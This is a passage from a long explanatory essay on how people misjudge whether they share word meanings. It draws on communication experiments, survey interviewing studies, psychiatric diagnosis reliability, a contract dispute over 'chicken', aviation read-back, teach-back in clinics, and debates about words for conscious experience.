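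Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, asked whether such differences affect communication. They first separated two kinds of similarity. A train is similar to a motorcycle because both are vehicles, and to a platform because people find them together. People who favoured similarity of kind when judging animals tended to do the same for manufactured objects (correlation 0.33). This partly supports the objection. Someone may say that a seal is more like a whale because of how she judges similarity in general, so her answer may reveal nothing specific about how she understands "seal".

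The researchers then had people play a guessing game. One player gave three clues to a word, such as "dog", "rope" and "walk" for "leash", and another player tried to guess it. Pairs with more similar preferences guessed correctly more often. The effect was only just statistically significant, and it appeared only when the researchers measured preferences using manufactured objects. Similar preferences helped mainly when both players tended to group things by kind. The game gives some evidence that differences in people's conceptions affect how well they understand each other, whether or not we call them differences in meaning.

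This is therefore a good objection to the estimate of ten to thirty variants, which mostly concerns personal conceptions. It does not explain away people's failure to notice their differences, because they also overestimated agreement in the 2019 experiment, where the question was whether a word applied.

### Feeling sure of a word

People can also be wrong about how well they know a word. Kominsky and Keil (2014), in *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, call one such error the "misplaced meaning" effect. Children and adults think they know more about word meanings than they do, because they underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to determine exactly what words refer to. Putnam knew that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but a less reflective person might assume that she could because she has used both words for years.

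The effect was stronger in young children, but adults showed it consistently. General overconfidence does not seem to explain it, since adults accurately judged their own performance on another language task that Kominsky and Keil gave them. Adults were aware that they could get the knowledge from elsewhere. But a person who thinks she already knows the difference between two trees has no reason to look it up, or to ask whether her neighbour distinguishes them the same way.

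Speakers make a related mistake when they overestimate how often listeners understand them. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly asked 40 speakers, each paired with a listener, to say ambiguous sentences so as to convey one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man might have the gun. The speakers expected their listeners to understand more often than the listeners did, even though the researchers had warned them that the sentences were ambiguous.

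The size of the error is easy to exaggerate. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, says that speakers were wrong 46% of the time when they thought a listener had understood. But he also says that listeners misunderstood only 39% of the sentences overall, which would mean that listeners understood more often when speakers thought they had failed. The numbers make more sense if speakers mistook 46% of the misunderstandings for successes and 12% of the successes for misunderstandings. They would then have expected listeners to understand about 72% of the sentences, when listeners understood 61%. Speakers would have been wrong about a quarter of the time when they believed a listener had understood.

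Schonwlad reports that the listeners were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. If this holds more widely, asking "Do you understand?" is a poor check, because people who have misunderstood may sincerely answer "yes". In a second experiment, other people who knew the intended meanings listened to recordings of the pairs. They did not systematically overestimate the speakers' success, so knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain why the speakers did. Keysar thinks the effort of speaking makes it harder for speakers to recognise how ambiguous their words are to somebody else.

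More recent experiments have found larger errors. In one that Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* quotes, Chinese speakers tried to convey one of several meanings of a phrase. They expected listeners to identify it 70% of the time, and the listeners thought they had done so 85% of the time. The true figure was about 44%. Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, used sentences such as "What time is it?", which a speaker might say out of curiosity, impatience, surprise or a wish to flirt. Listeners saw a translation, heard a recording and chose one of four intentions:

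| Listeners | Language they heard | Correct | Believed they were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | Spanish | 42% | 89% |
| Italian speakers | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Italian speakers | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |

Guessing would have given 25%. Ren and colleagues found that listeners overestimated their understanding most when the language was their own or close to it. They also acknowledge that people usually overestimate how well they do on hard tasks. Recognising an intention from one recorded sentence is hard, and the overestimate is probably smaller in ordinary conversation, where people have more information.

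In all these experiments, listeners had to work out which of several meanings a speaker intended. None tested whether people notice that a word means something different to someone else, but they make it plausible that familiar words are more likely than unfamiliar ones to cause unnoticed misunderstandings. A visitor who has never heard the word "rowan" knows to ask what it means. Martí and colleagues point out that toxicologists use "hazard" for anything that could cause harm, however unlikely, including water. A reader who takes the word to mean "danger" will probably not realise there is anything to ask about.

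People may trust machines in the same way. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, found that German-speaking students expected a chatbot to detect sarcasm that depended on events it had no information about.

### Evidence of understanding in conversation

Lupyan and colleagues suggest three explanations for how people manage to talk to each other despite differing this much and being so unaware of it. The differences may not matter in everyday conversation, people may quickly repair the problems they cause, or serious misunderstandings may be more common than anyone acknowledges. Most of the experiments cannot show how well people repair problems. Listeners in Ren's experiment heard recordings and could not ask the speaker anything, and Duan and Lupyan note that their guessing game did not allow for repair either.

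In a 1991 chapter, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described grounding, the process by which speakers establish that others have understood an utterance well enough for the purpose at hand. On their account, the speaker needs some evidence that the listener has understood, and the listener usually provides it without being asked.

Clark and Edward Schaefer had earlier ranked the kinds of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest. Suppose Leila asks Owen to count the households in a building. The weakest evidence that he has understood is that he keeps listening. The next is that he moves on to a suitable next step, such as asking which floor to start on, followed by nodding or saying "uh-huh". He gives stronger evidence if he demonstrates what he has understood, for example by asking "So four students sharing a flat are one household?" The strongest is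 repeating her words exactly.

Exact repetition is good evidence that Owen heard an address or a telephone number correctly, but much weaker evidence of what he means by a word. He can repeat "households" perfectly, or nod, while planning to count addresses. The question about the students is the best evidence of the five, because Leila's answer will be different if she means something else. But Owen has to think of the students. If he had asked about a married couple in a house of their own, she would have said yes without learning whether they meant different things.

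Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their joint effort low, so they look for only as much evidence of understanding as their purpose seems to require. This is sensible, since nobody could finish a conversation while checking every word, but it also allows differences to go unnoticed for years. Two people can accept "She waved her arm" as understood many times without finding out that only one of them counts the hand as part of the arm.

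### Shared names without definitions

People can also build a shared way of referring to things from almost nothing. In *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (1986), Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave two students identical sets of 12 tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes. A screen kept the students from seeing each other's figures. One student, the director, had to help the other, the matcher, put her figures in the same order as the director's. They did this six times with the same figures, in a different order each time.

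None of the figures had an established name. A director might begin by saying that one looked like a person ice skating with two arms out in front. The matcher could accept this, ask a question or offer her own description, and they went on until both were satisfied that they had the same figure in mind. In later rounds they could rely on what they had already agreed, and the descriptions became much shorter, until "the ice skater" was enough to identify the figure.

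The pair never defined "the ice skater". They established the name by using it, and they could check that they meant the same figure by comparing the order of their figures. This behavioural test shows only that the name picks out the same figure from these 12. One student may have been looking at the arms and the other at the legs, so they might disagree about which figure was the skater if a new one had similar arms but different legs.

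The names also depend on a shared history. Michael Schober and Clark later had other people listen to such conversations and try to arrange the figures themselves. These overhearers did worse than the matchers, although they heard every word. A matcher who is lost can say so and get a new description, but an overhearer has only the descriptions that satisfied someone else. Two colleagues may therefore understand each other when they use a term that a third person still misunderstands after sitting through all their meetings.

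The students working with the tangrams knew that they had no common names for the figures, so they looked for evidence of understanding from the start. Leila and Owen already had the word "household" and could each use it fluently, and they discovered their difference only because Leila became suspicious. The tangrams therefore don't show that conversation will sort out most differences in meaning.

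### Arguing about a word

People sometimes stop to discuss what a word means. The Swedish researcher Jenny Myrendal calls this word meaning negotiation and has studied it in online discussion forums. It begins when a participant picks out a word that someone else has used, because its meaning is unclear or because they object to how it was used. The participants then discuss the word instead of the original topic, at least for a while.

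Myrendal found that participants use both definition-like explanations and examples. If Tom wrote that the council should fund the chess club like any other sports club, Ines might object that chess is not a sport. Tom could answer with a partial definition, that a sport is a contest that tests endurance. Ines could reply with the counterexample of an all-night card game. Tom would then have to accept cards as a sport, add a condition to his definition or explain why the example does not count. Each explanation suggests new cases to try, which may show that it needs changing.

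The biologists who contradicted themselves about behaviour had no such exchange to prompt them. But when someone revises a definition during an exchange like this, the new definition may not match how they used the word before. Someone who wants the chess club to get its money has a reason to propose a broad definition of "sport", and the discussion may be partly about what the word *ought* to cover.

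These negotiations also begin only after someone notices a problem, so studying them can't show how many differences go unnoticed. Celeste Kidd, the senior researcher on the penguin experiment, told Scientific American that questions like "What do you mean?" can keep a dispute from going wrong. That is good advice for people who are already arguing, but people who believe they agree need another reason to ask, such as knowing that a decision depends on the word. They will probably learn more by asking whether the word covers a doubtful case than by asking whether the other person understands. Survey interviewers can give everyone a definition before any misunderstanding appears.

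## How surveys, psychiatry, contracts and aviation check meaning

Many survey organisations tell interviewers not to explain the terms in their questions. Suppose an interviewer for a US government survey asks a woman whether she had more than one job last week. She says that she babysits for several families and asks whether that is one job or several. The survey's official definition counts babysitting for several employers as one job, but an interviewer who follows the strictest rules will only repeat the question or say something like "Whatever it means to you".

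The rules exist because an interviewer who explains a question might steer people towards an answer, and because answers seem easier to compare if everyone has heard the same words. But people who hear the same words are answering the same question only if they already understand those words in the same way.

### Surveys

*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Conrad and Schober used invented cases with known answers to measure how much accuracy is lost under the rules. They published the experiment in full in 1997. People in a laboratory answered 12 questions from government surveys by telephone on behalf of fictional people, using floor plans, receipts and descriptions of those people's circumstances. All the interviewers had spent about an hour learning the official definitions. Half could only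 read out the questions and probe neutrally, while the other half could also explain the questions in their own words.

One question asked how many half bathrooms a house had. Some floor plans showed a small room with a toilet and a sink, which is clearly a half bathroom. Others showed a room with only one fixture, and the official definition requires two. In straightforward cases, people answered correctly 97% of the time if the interviewer could not explain terms and 98% if the interviewer could. In complicated cases, the figures were 28% and 87%.

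Guessing would be right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and several of the 12 were of that kind. The 28% therefore suggests that people were probably following an everyday meaning that conflicts with the official definition, rather than simply being confused. The figure does not show how often real surveys go wrong, because the researchers designed half of the cases to be complicated. Explanations also lengthened the median interview from 3.41 to 11.47 minutes.

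An interviewer might explain a term only when someone asks, or whenever it seems necessary, and might read out the official definition or put it in other words. Conrad and Schober, in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, report a comparison of these options that they made with Scott Fricker:

| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers in complicated cases |
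|---|---|
| Explain nothing | 28% |
| Read out the definition if asked | 59% |
| Explain in their own words if asked | 55% |
| Read out the definition, asked or not | 66% |
| Explain in their own words, asked or not | 87% |

The highest and lowest figures match those of the earlier experiment, so the researchers may have reused its interviews. Making official definitions available on request roughly doubled accuracy, but people still got about 40% of the complicated cases wrong. Even when interviewers could explain freely, people asked for help in only 47% of these cases.

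One reason might be that it is awkward to tell a stranger that you are unsure what "bedroom" means. But removing this obstacle was not enough on its own in a computer version of the survey, where respondents could click on a word to see its definition. If the instructions said that they needed the definitions to be sure of understanding the questions correctly, they clicked in 83% of the complicated cases. If the instructions said only that definitions were available, they clicked in 23%, less often than people had asked by telephone. Without being told that they needed the definitions, most seem not to have suspected that an ordinary word had a special meaning.

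People are more likely to check what a term means when a mistake would affect them. In another experiment, some participants answered a survey question about the number of bedrooms in a house, and others had to count the bedrooms to look up the rent. Those looking up the rent asked for definitions in about 48% of complicated cases, twice as often as those answering the survey.

Giving people an irrelevant part of a definition can also prompt them to ask for the rest. Researchers asked how many people live in a house, and told some participants that live-in servants count. The fictional household had no servants, but these participants asked for the full definition 43% of the time, compared with 25% for those who got only the question. When the researchers instead added a rule that applied to the household, such as one about children away at college, people asked only 21% of the time. They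 already had the information they needed, although they could not have known that. The irrelevant detail apparently showed people that a familiar word was less simple than it looked.

#### Real households and real purchases

These experiments would matter little if most people's circumstances were straightforward, so Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, interviewed 227 people across the United States about their own homes and purchases. In the first interview, the interviewers did not explain any terms. About a week later, a different interviewer asked each person the same ten questions, and for about half of the respondents, this interviewer could explain the terms.

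People changed 11% of their answers when the second interview was like the first, and 22% when the interviewer could explain the questions. A changed answer is not necessarily better, so the researchers also asked people who reported purchases to list them. In the first interviews, 57% of the listed purchases fitted the official definition. In the second interviews, the figure was still 57% without explanations but rose to 95% with them.

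One respondent said that five people lived in the home, then mentioned a sister who was at college but came back for the summer. The interviewer, who knew the definition that would have settled whether to count her but was not allowed to give it, asked how many people the respondent would say live there. The answer was still five. In the second interview, the interviewer said not to count anyone away at school, and the respondent changed the answer to four. Like Leila and Owen, the interviewer and the respondent had both used the word "live" without trouble, and the respondent had even raised the doubtful case.

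The lists of purchases also show that better wording would solve only part of the problem. People who misunderstood "moving expenses" mostly included either their own travel costs or the cost of moving themselves with a rented truck, when the survey meant only professional movers. A sentence added to the question could rule out both mistakes. But the researchers divided the definition of "household furniture" into 26 parts, and people had misunderstood 23 of them. A question that ruled out all of those mistakes would be too long for anyone to listen to.

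In a sample of transcribed interviews, respondents asked for an explanation of only 4% of the questions, even though the interviewers had encouraged them to ask. The interviewers volunteered nearly all the explanations, and 95% of the definitions they gave were accurate. Some respondents had given them a clue by describing their circumstances instead of answering. If a respondent says "We've had some plumbing work done" instead of "yes", the interviewer can apply the definition to the case. This is an efficient way to check meaning because the respondent knows the facts, the interviewer knows the definition, and neither has to guess what the other is missing.

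The researchers could not check the answers against receipts, and they learned nothing about purchases people wrongly left out in both interviews. The 95% therefore shows that people were using the official meaning when they listed their purchases, but not that their lists were complete. The interviewers who could explain had also warned people beforehand that official definitions might differ from their own, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the explanations.

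#### What counts as smoking a cigarette

Schober and Conrad also worked with Anna Suessbrick on a survey about tobacco, which begins by asking people whether they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their entire life. People interpreted this seemingly precise question differently. When the researchers asked them afterwards what they had counted, some said they had included cigars, pipes or marijuana, while others had left out cigarettes they had only taken a puff from or had not bought themselves.

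Not all of these differences affected the answers. Somebody who has never smoked anything will correctly say "no" whatever they think a cigarette is. In an analysis of 125 people, respondents differed from the official definitions on at least one feature 59% of the time, and in 45% of those cases they changed their answer after reading the definition. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* (Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad, 2018) reports that 12% changed their answer to the question about 100 cigarettes. A later part of the survey depends on this question, so these people would have answered questions meant for somebody else.

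Some of the 12% may have changed their minds for other reasons. In the household survey, people changed 11% of their answers without hearing a definition. In the smoking interviews, interviewers sometimes failed to explain a term when they should have, and some explanations did not help or seemed to make people's understanding worse.

#### Whether explaining biases the answers

In *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested the old worry that interviewers who speak freely will each influence people in their own way. In a national face-to-face survey, they found that interviewers' explanations improved the answers without making them depend much more on who asked the questions. We should expect this if the interviewers all explain the same definition.

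It is harder to check whether people have understood a question about their opinions. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, asked 490 people both factual and opinion questions, then repeated some of them with or without explanations. Explanations led people to change their answers more, by a similar amount for both kinds of question. The researchers treat this as a sign of better understanding, which is reasonable for factual questions because earlier studies had checked such changes against lists of purchases or known answers. No such check exists for whether somebody expects "good times financially". An interviewer who explains what "good times" means might correct a misunderstanding or influence the person's opinion, and either would show up as a changed answer.

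### Psychiatry

Survey researchers can define "furniture" for their purposes and teach that definition to their interviewers. Psychiatrists, however, use diagnostic terms that thousands of colleagues learned in different places, and for a long time they had no common written standard. By the 1960s, American hospitals were diagnosing schizophrenia far more often than British ones, which more often diagnosed affective disorders such as depression and mania. Hospital statistics could not show whether the two countries had different patients or their doctors used the words differently.

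The US–UK Diagnostic Project, published as a book by John Cooper and colleagues in 1972, tested whether psychiatrists in the two countries used diagnostic terms in the same way. One team interviewed newly admitted patients in New York and London hospitals, using the same method in both cities, and made its own diagnoses. These differed much less between the cities than the hospitals' diagnoses did, so a large part of the difference came from how doctors used the terms. An early comparison of two hospitals also found some real differences between the patients, but the hospital records alone would have made these look much larger.

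The project also showed psychiatrists videotaped interviews, so that doctors who had trained in different places could judge the same patient. It then looked for the kind of patient on whom the hospitals disagreed. Patients with similar symptoms mostly received similar diagnoses in New York and London, but New York doctors tended to diagnose schizophrenia in patients with severely disturbed moods but not very disorganised thinking or behaviour. Knowing which patients two groups disagree about is more useful than knowing only that they disagree, because it tells them which part of the definition to discuss.

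#### Written criteria

Psychiatrists responded mainly by writing explicit definitions. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* describes how John Feighner, a trainee psychiatrist, urged a group at Washington University to review earlier work on diagnosis. The group began meeting in 1967 and went on to write new diagnostic criteria, which it published in 1972. In 1980, the American Psychiatric Association adopted the approach for the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III. According to *The Changing Concept in the History of Schizophrenia*, the manual replaced loose descriptions of schizophrenia that relied on psychological theories with lists of symptoms, minimum durations and rules for excluding other conditions.

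Most such criteria do not require every symptom on the list. The current manual, DSM-5, requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, including low mood or a loss of interest. Two patients who each have five may therefore share only one symptom. This means doctors can agree completely about who has depression and still have different typical patients in mind.

The criteria seemed to work. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, collect the values of Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, from studies before and after the change:

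| Diagnosis | Review of studies before DSM-III | DSM-III field trials | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Anxiety (in DSM-5, generalised anxiety disorder) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

Clinicians' agreement on diagnoses rose sharply in the DSM-III trials but was lower in the DSM-5 trials than before written criteria existed. The DSM-5 trials found a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.28 for depression.

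The best results in the DSM-III trials were for broad groups of disorders, and it is easier to agree that a patient has some anxiety disorder than to agree on which one. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, so a low kappa can reflect differences in what the patient told them as well as in how they understand "depression". The lower agreement in the DSM-5 trials therefore does not show that doctors had become worse at using the criteria.

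The standard for acceptable agreement changed too. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss considered a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7. The DSM-5 trial researchers called a kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Two of the four DSM-5 figures were good by this newer standard, though all four were too low to satisfy Spitzer and Fleiss.

#### The same written case

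Giving every doctor the same written description removes differences in what patients say. Boberg and colleagues did this with 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, who made 1,902 diagnoses. Each doctor read up to two of nine cases and chose from 30 disorders in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, which also gives written criteria. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with many judges who have each seen different cases, was 0.48. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

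Agreement varied widely between cases. The researchers had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each case, and 94% of doctors gave it for bipolar disorder, 92% for obsessive–compulsive disorder and 88% for depression. For the three cases of schizophrenia, only 37%, 43% and 54% did, and doctors often chose obsessive–compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder instead. Experience made no significant difference, and qualified psychiatrists did not agree significantly more than trainees.

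The doctors had read the same words, so they must have differed in how they interpreted the symptoms or applied the diagnostic terms. They may also have relied on their sense of a typical patient instead of checking the criteria, much as students judged sports without consulting their own lists of features. They could not ask the patient further questions, as they would in a clinic. The overall figure also depends on the choice of cases. Four of the nine involved schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder, so a set with more cases of depression would probably have produced higher agreement.

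#### Agreement without validity

Even perfect agreement between doctors would not show that a diagnosis is valid, meaning it picks out a real condition. Suppose a manual defined a disorder as having red hair and sleeping badly. Doctors could apply this definition consistently, but the patients would not share an illness, and the diagnosis would not help anyone treat them.

The people who wrote DSM-III knew this. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains that they put agreement first and left validity for later because they had too little evidence about it. In 1970, the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze had suggested kinds of evidence for validity that can't come from comparing two doctors' diagnoses. If a diagnosis is valid, the condition might run in families, take a characteristic course, respond to particular treatments or show up in laboratory tests.

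Pursuing agreement can also change what a term means. *The Changing Concept in the History of Schizophrenia* argues that the DSM-III criteria favoured symptoms that doctors can easily observe or patients can report, such as hallucinations. Lack of motivation and problems with thinking, which are harder to put on a checklist, received less attention. Doctors who adopted the new criteria might therefore have agreed more because they were applying "schizophrenia" to something narrower, not because they had come to understand the older idea in the same way.

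### Contracts

Lawyers often begin a long contract by defining its main terms. This prevents many disputes, but only over words that someone thought to define. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a federal court in New York had to decide what "chicken" meant in a contract that didn't define it.

A Swiss company ordered frozen chickens in two sizes from a New York seller. The contracts specified the weight and grade of the birds and required government inspection, but did not mention their age. Many of the larger birds that arrived were stewing chickens, which are older and tougher. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling or frying, while the seller said it meant any chicken. Nobody argued over the smaller birds because a chicken of that size has to be young, so they fitted both meanings, like Ruth and Karim's dozen activities.

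The judge, Henry Friendly, looked at how the parties and other traders had used the word. The buyer wrote its cables mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". It claimed it did so because the German "Huhn" covered older birds and "chicken" did not. The seller's representative testified that he had asked the buyer's agent whether the buyer wanted "Huhn", and that the agent had said yes. A trader testifying for the buyer said he would understand "chicken" to mean a broiler. But in his own orders he wrote "broiler" when he wanted young birds and "fowl" when he wanted old ones, so he evidently did not rely on others to understand "chicken" as he did.

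Friendly also considered government regulations, which listed stewing chickens as a class of chicken, and the price, which was below the market price for broilers. He decided that the buyer had not proved that the contracts used "chicken" in its narrower sense. The buyer therefore had to bear the loss, but the ruling did not show that the two companies had meant the same thing when they signed, and they very probably had not.

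One of the seller's own suppliers had used a better check. When he received an order for "chickens", he asked whether the seller wanted fowl or frying chickens, so the seller had to choose between the two possible meanings. If the buyer and seller had asked each other the same question, they would have discovered their disagreement before any chickens were shipped.

Many judges first ask whether a term has a plain meaning, and if they think it does, they may refuse to consider what the parties said during negotiations. The result then depends on the judge's sense of how other people understand the term. In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson asked laypeople and judges whether disputed contract terms covered particular events, and how many others would agree with them. Both groups overestimated how many would agree.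 A judge may therefore find a term plain even though many competent speakers read it differently.

This is the same mistake people made about penguins and seals, and legal training evidently does not prevent it. A judge could reduce the risk by asking a sample of ordinary speakers or traders whether the term covers the disputed event, and some lawyers have begun putting such questions to language models. But if the parties belonged to a trade with its own usage, a survey of the public would measure the wrong usage. And if the sample is evenly split, the term is ambiguous, and the court still has to decide who wins.

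### Spoken instructions

Pilots and air traffic controllers have to catch misunderstandings immediately, so they use read-back, in which the pilot repeats the important parts of an instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. If a controller clears an aircraft to descend to eleven thousand feet and the pilot reads back "ten thousand", the controller can correct the number at once. The check works because the pilot's reply repeats any error in what the pilot understood. It fails if the controller is busy and hears what they expect to hear.

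Read-back is a much weaker check when a pilot hears every word correctly but understands one of them differently. In March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The crew of one, a KLM flight, had just received a clearance for the route to follow *after* take-off, but not permission to take off. The first officer read the route back and added words that sounded like "we are now at take-off". The controller seems to have understood this to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, but it had already begun to accelerate. The controller then told the crew to stand by, but another radio call interfered with the message.

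The accident had several causes, including fog, interference and the captain's haste. The crew's read-back of the route did not reveal that they thought they could take off, because a crew that understood the clearance would have repeated the same route. Aviation authorities later restricted the word "take-off" in radio messages to giving or cancelling permission to take off, and told controllers and pilots to say "departure" at other times. This local definition makes the misunderstanding less likely.

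A field's defined terms prevent misunderstanding only when people use them. In 1990, the crew of an Avianca flight that was running out of fuel near New York told controllers that they needed "priority". They did not declare an "emergency", which would have required controllers to treat the flight as one. The aircraft crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Repeating the word "priority" back to the crew would not have shown either side how urgent the other thought the situation was. A controller would have learned more by asking how many minutes of fuel remained.

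#### Asking patients to explain or demonstrate

Doctors and nurses have a similar problem when they tell patients how to take a medicine, because a patient can repeat an instruction correctly without understanding it. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels* (2006), Terry Davis and colleagues showed patients a label that read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Among patients with poor reading skills, 71% could state the instruction correctly, but only 35% could show how many tablets they would take in a day.

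Patients who think "two tablets twice daily" means two a day can still repeat the words. If they are asked to choose the number of tablets for a day, they have to use what they think the words mean, so those who have misunderstood will probably choose a different number. A paraphrase that applies the instruction, such as "two when I get up and two at bedtime", is also good evidence of understanding, but "two tablets, two times each day" is hardly better than repetition.

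In clinics, the paraphrase check is called teach-back. The clinician asks the patient to explain the instruction in their own words, or to show what they will do, and explains it again if the patient has misunderstood. Clinicians usually present teach-back as a test of how well they explained things, so that patients do not feel tested. Teach-back also addresses a problem found in the survey experiments, because patients can get help without first realising that they are confused.

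*Closing the Loop* (2003), by Dean Schillinger and colleagues, analysed recordings of doctors talking to patients who had diabetes and difficulty understanding health information. The doctors checked patients' recall or understanding of only about one in eight of the new ideas they introduced. Patients whose doctors checked were more likely to have their blood sugar under control. But the study was small and did not assign doctors to check, so those who did may also have given better care in other ways.

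A demonstration covers only the case the patient demonstrates. Someone who correctly counts out four tablets for tomorrow may still think that "daily" allows them to skip days when they feel well, or that they should take four at once if they forget the morning dose. The clinician has to know which of these mistakes are common and ask about them, just as the supplier had to know that some customers say "chickens" when they want fowl.

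## Words for conscious experience

Words such as "pain", "consciousness" and "what it is like" are hard to check with either definitions or behavioural tests. People who try to define them tend to fall back on near-synonyms, and two people might apply them to the same cases while having different experiences. A nurse can check what a patient means by "four tablets" by having him count them out. If he says that his knee hurts, she can ask where and how badly, and watch him climb the stairs, but she can't compare his pain directly with her own.

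### A small circle of synonyms

Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for the kind of consciousness that consists in having experiences. In a phrase Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974, a state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to taste coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to grow a fingernail. If Ines asks Tom what "something it is like" means, he will probably mention experience, feeling or awareness, and if she asks what those mean, he may well return to "what it is like". Technical terms don't help much because, as Mandik (2016) points out in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, philosophers define "qualia", "phenomenal property", "what-it's-like-ness" and similar terms through one another. Two people could agree on many such definitions without learning whether they would agree about whether a snail is conscious.

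In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, Schwitzgebel explains why other kinds of definition do no better. We can define a rectangle by listing its simpler features, but the concept of phenomenal consciousness doesn't seem to have simpler parts, and researchers would reject any that someone proposed. We can define a heart as the organ that pumps blood, but researchers disagree about what consciousness does, or whether it does anything. Chalmers suspects that "conscious" is among the bedrock words, so his method of elimination may not help either.

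Most people also get little practice with the word. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, reports that "consciousness" occurs 21,011 times in a large collection of American English. About 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and many of the others just mean being awake. In a database of conversations with children, the children said "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times. He found only one use of a word like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story about a sick rabbit. Adults therefore have hardly any chances to correct how a child uses "conscious", compared with the many they have for "hurt".

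### Locke's flowers and Wittgenstein's beetle

People might associate different experiences with the same word, even one they use constantly. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke imagined that a violet looks to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and the other way round. Both men learned to call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", so they sort flowers alike and never disagree about a name. Locke thought that neither could ever discover the difference, because one man's mind can't pass into another man's body to see how things appear there. He also thought that people's experiences were usually very similar, and that proving otherwise would be of little use to anyone.

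Philosophers now call Locke's example the inverted spectrum. Goodman's "grue" differed from "green" only in cases that nobody had yet examined, so examining them could reveal which one a speaker meant, but Locke's two men could compare every flower that will ever exist without discovering that their colour experiences differ.

A crude swap might show up, however. People judge the most vivid yellow to be lighter than the most vivid blue, and someone whose experiences of the two had simply changed places should say the opposite. To stay hidden, an inversion has to preserve all such relations. Suppose that E₁(x) is how a surface x looks to one man and E₂(x) is how it looks to the other, and that d measures how different two experiences are. The inversion is a function π that turns the first man's experiences into the second man's:

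E₂(x) = π(E₁(x)), where d(π(a), π(b)) = d(a, b) for all experiences a and b

The two men will then agree about which colours match and which look more alike. The psychologist Stephen Palmer argued in 1999 that behaviour can reveal only how a person's colour experiences relate to one another. Colour science would have to settle whether human colour experience is symmetrical enough for any such π to exist, apart from the one that changes nothing. If no such π exists, a long enough series of comparisons would expose every inversion.

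In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only from looking at their own. The boxes might all contain different things, or things that keep changing, and some might be empty. Wittgenstein says that if these people still have a use for the word "beetle", it does not name the thing in the box, because the contents make no difference to how anyone uses the word.

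These examples seem to support opposite conclusions about meaning. Locke held that words stand primarily for ideas in the speaker's own mind, so the two men mean different things by "blue" and could never find out. Wittgenstein's example suggests that they mean the same thing, since a difference that can't affect how anyone uses, teaches or corrects a word is not a difference in its meaning. He accepted that people have pains, but rejected the idea that "pain" gets its meaning by labelling a private object. He suggested that a hurt child learns from adults to say "it hurts" instead of just crying, so the word is connected from the start with things other people can see.

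Wittgenstein's conclusion is more convincing for the ordinary word "blue", which applies to violets, and the two men agree about violets. But it is harder to accept that no difference between the men remains. Each can also talk about "the way violets look to me", and this phrase might work like "my front door", which everybody understands in the same way although it refers to a different door for each speaker. In that case the men share all their meanings and still differ in a way that their words can't convey. A follower of Wittgenstein would reply that we understand "my front door" partly because we can visit each other's front doors.

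Some differences in experience affect behaviour. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) mentions people with pain asymbolia, who recognise their pains but no longer find them unpleasant. He asks whether they have the same concept of pain as the rest of us or a thinner one. If a doctor only asked them to say "pain" whenever they felt pain, they might answer like anybody else. She would be more likely to notice the difference by watching whether they tried to make the pain stop.

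### Thirty conversations about consciousness

Between 2008 and 2018, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch asked dozens of people what they meant by "consciousness". Most were academics in cognitive science, AI, machine learning or mathematics he met in graduate school or at intellectual gatherings. When a conversation turned to consciousness, he joined it and tried to get somebody to talk to him, usually for one to three hours. He describes the results in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023).

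He first asked each person whether they were conscious. About three people said "no" or that they didn't know, and he left them out. He asked the others how they could tell, and they said they just could. He then asked them to attend to whatever they were detecting and describe it. If they answered with a near-synonym such as "awareness", he pressed them to describe the structure of the process instead, in enough detail that he could in principle check whether another mind had it. This often took two to five attempts.

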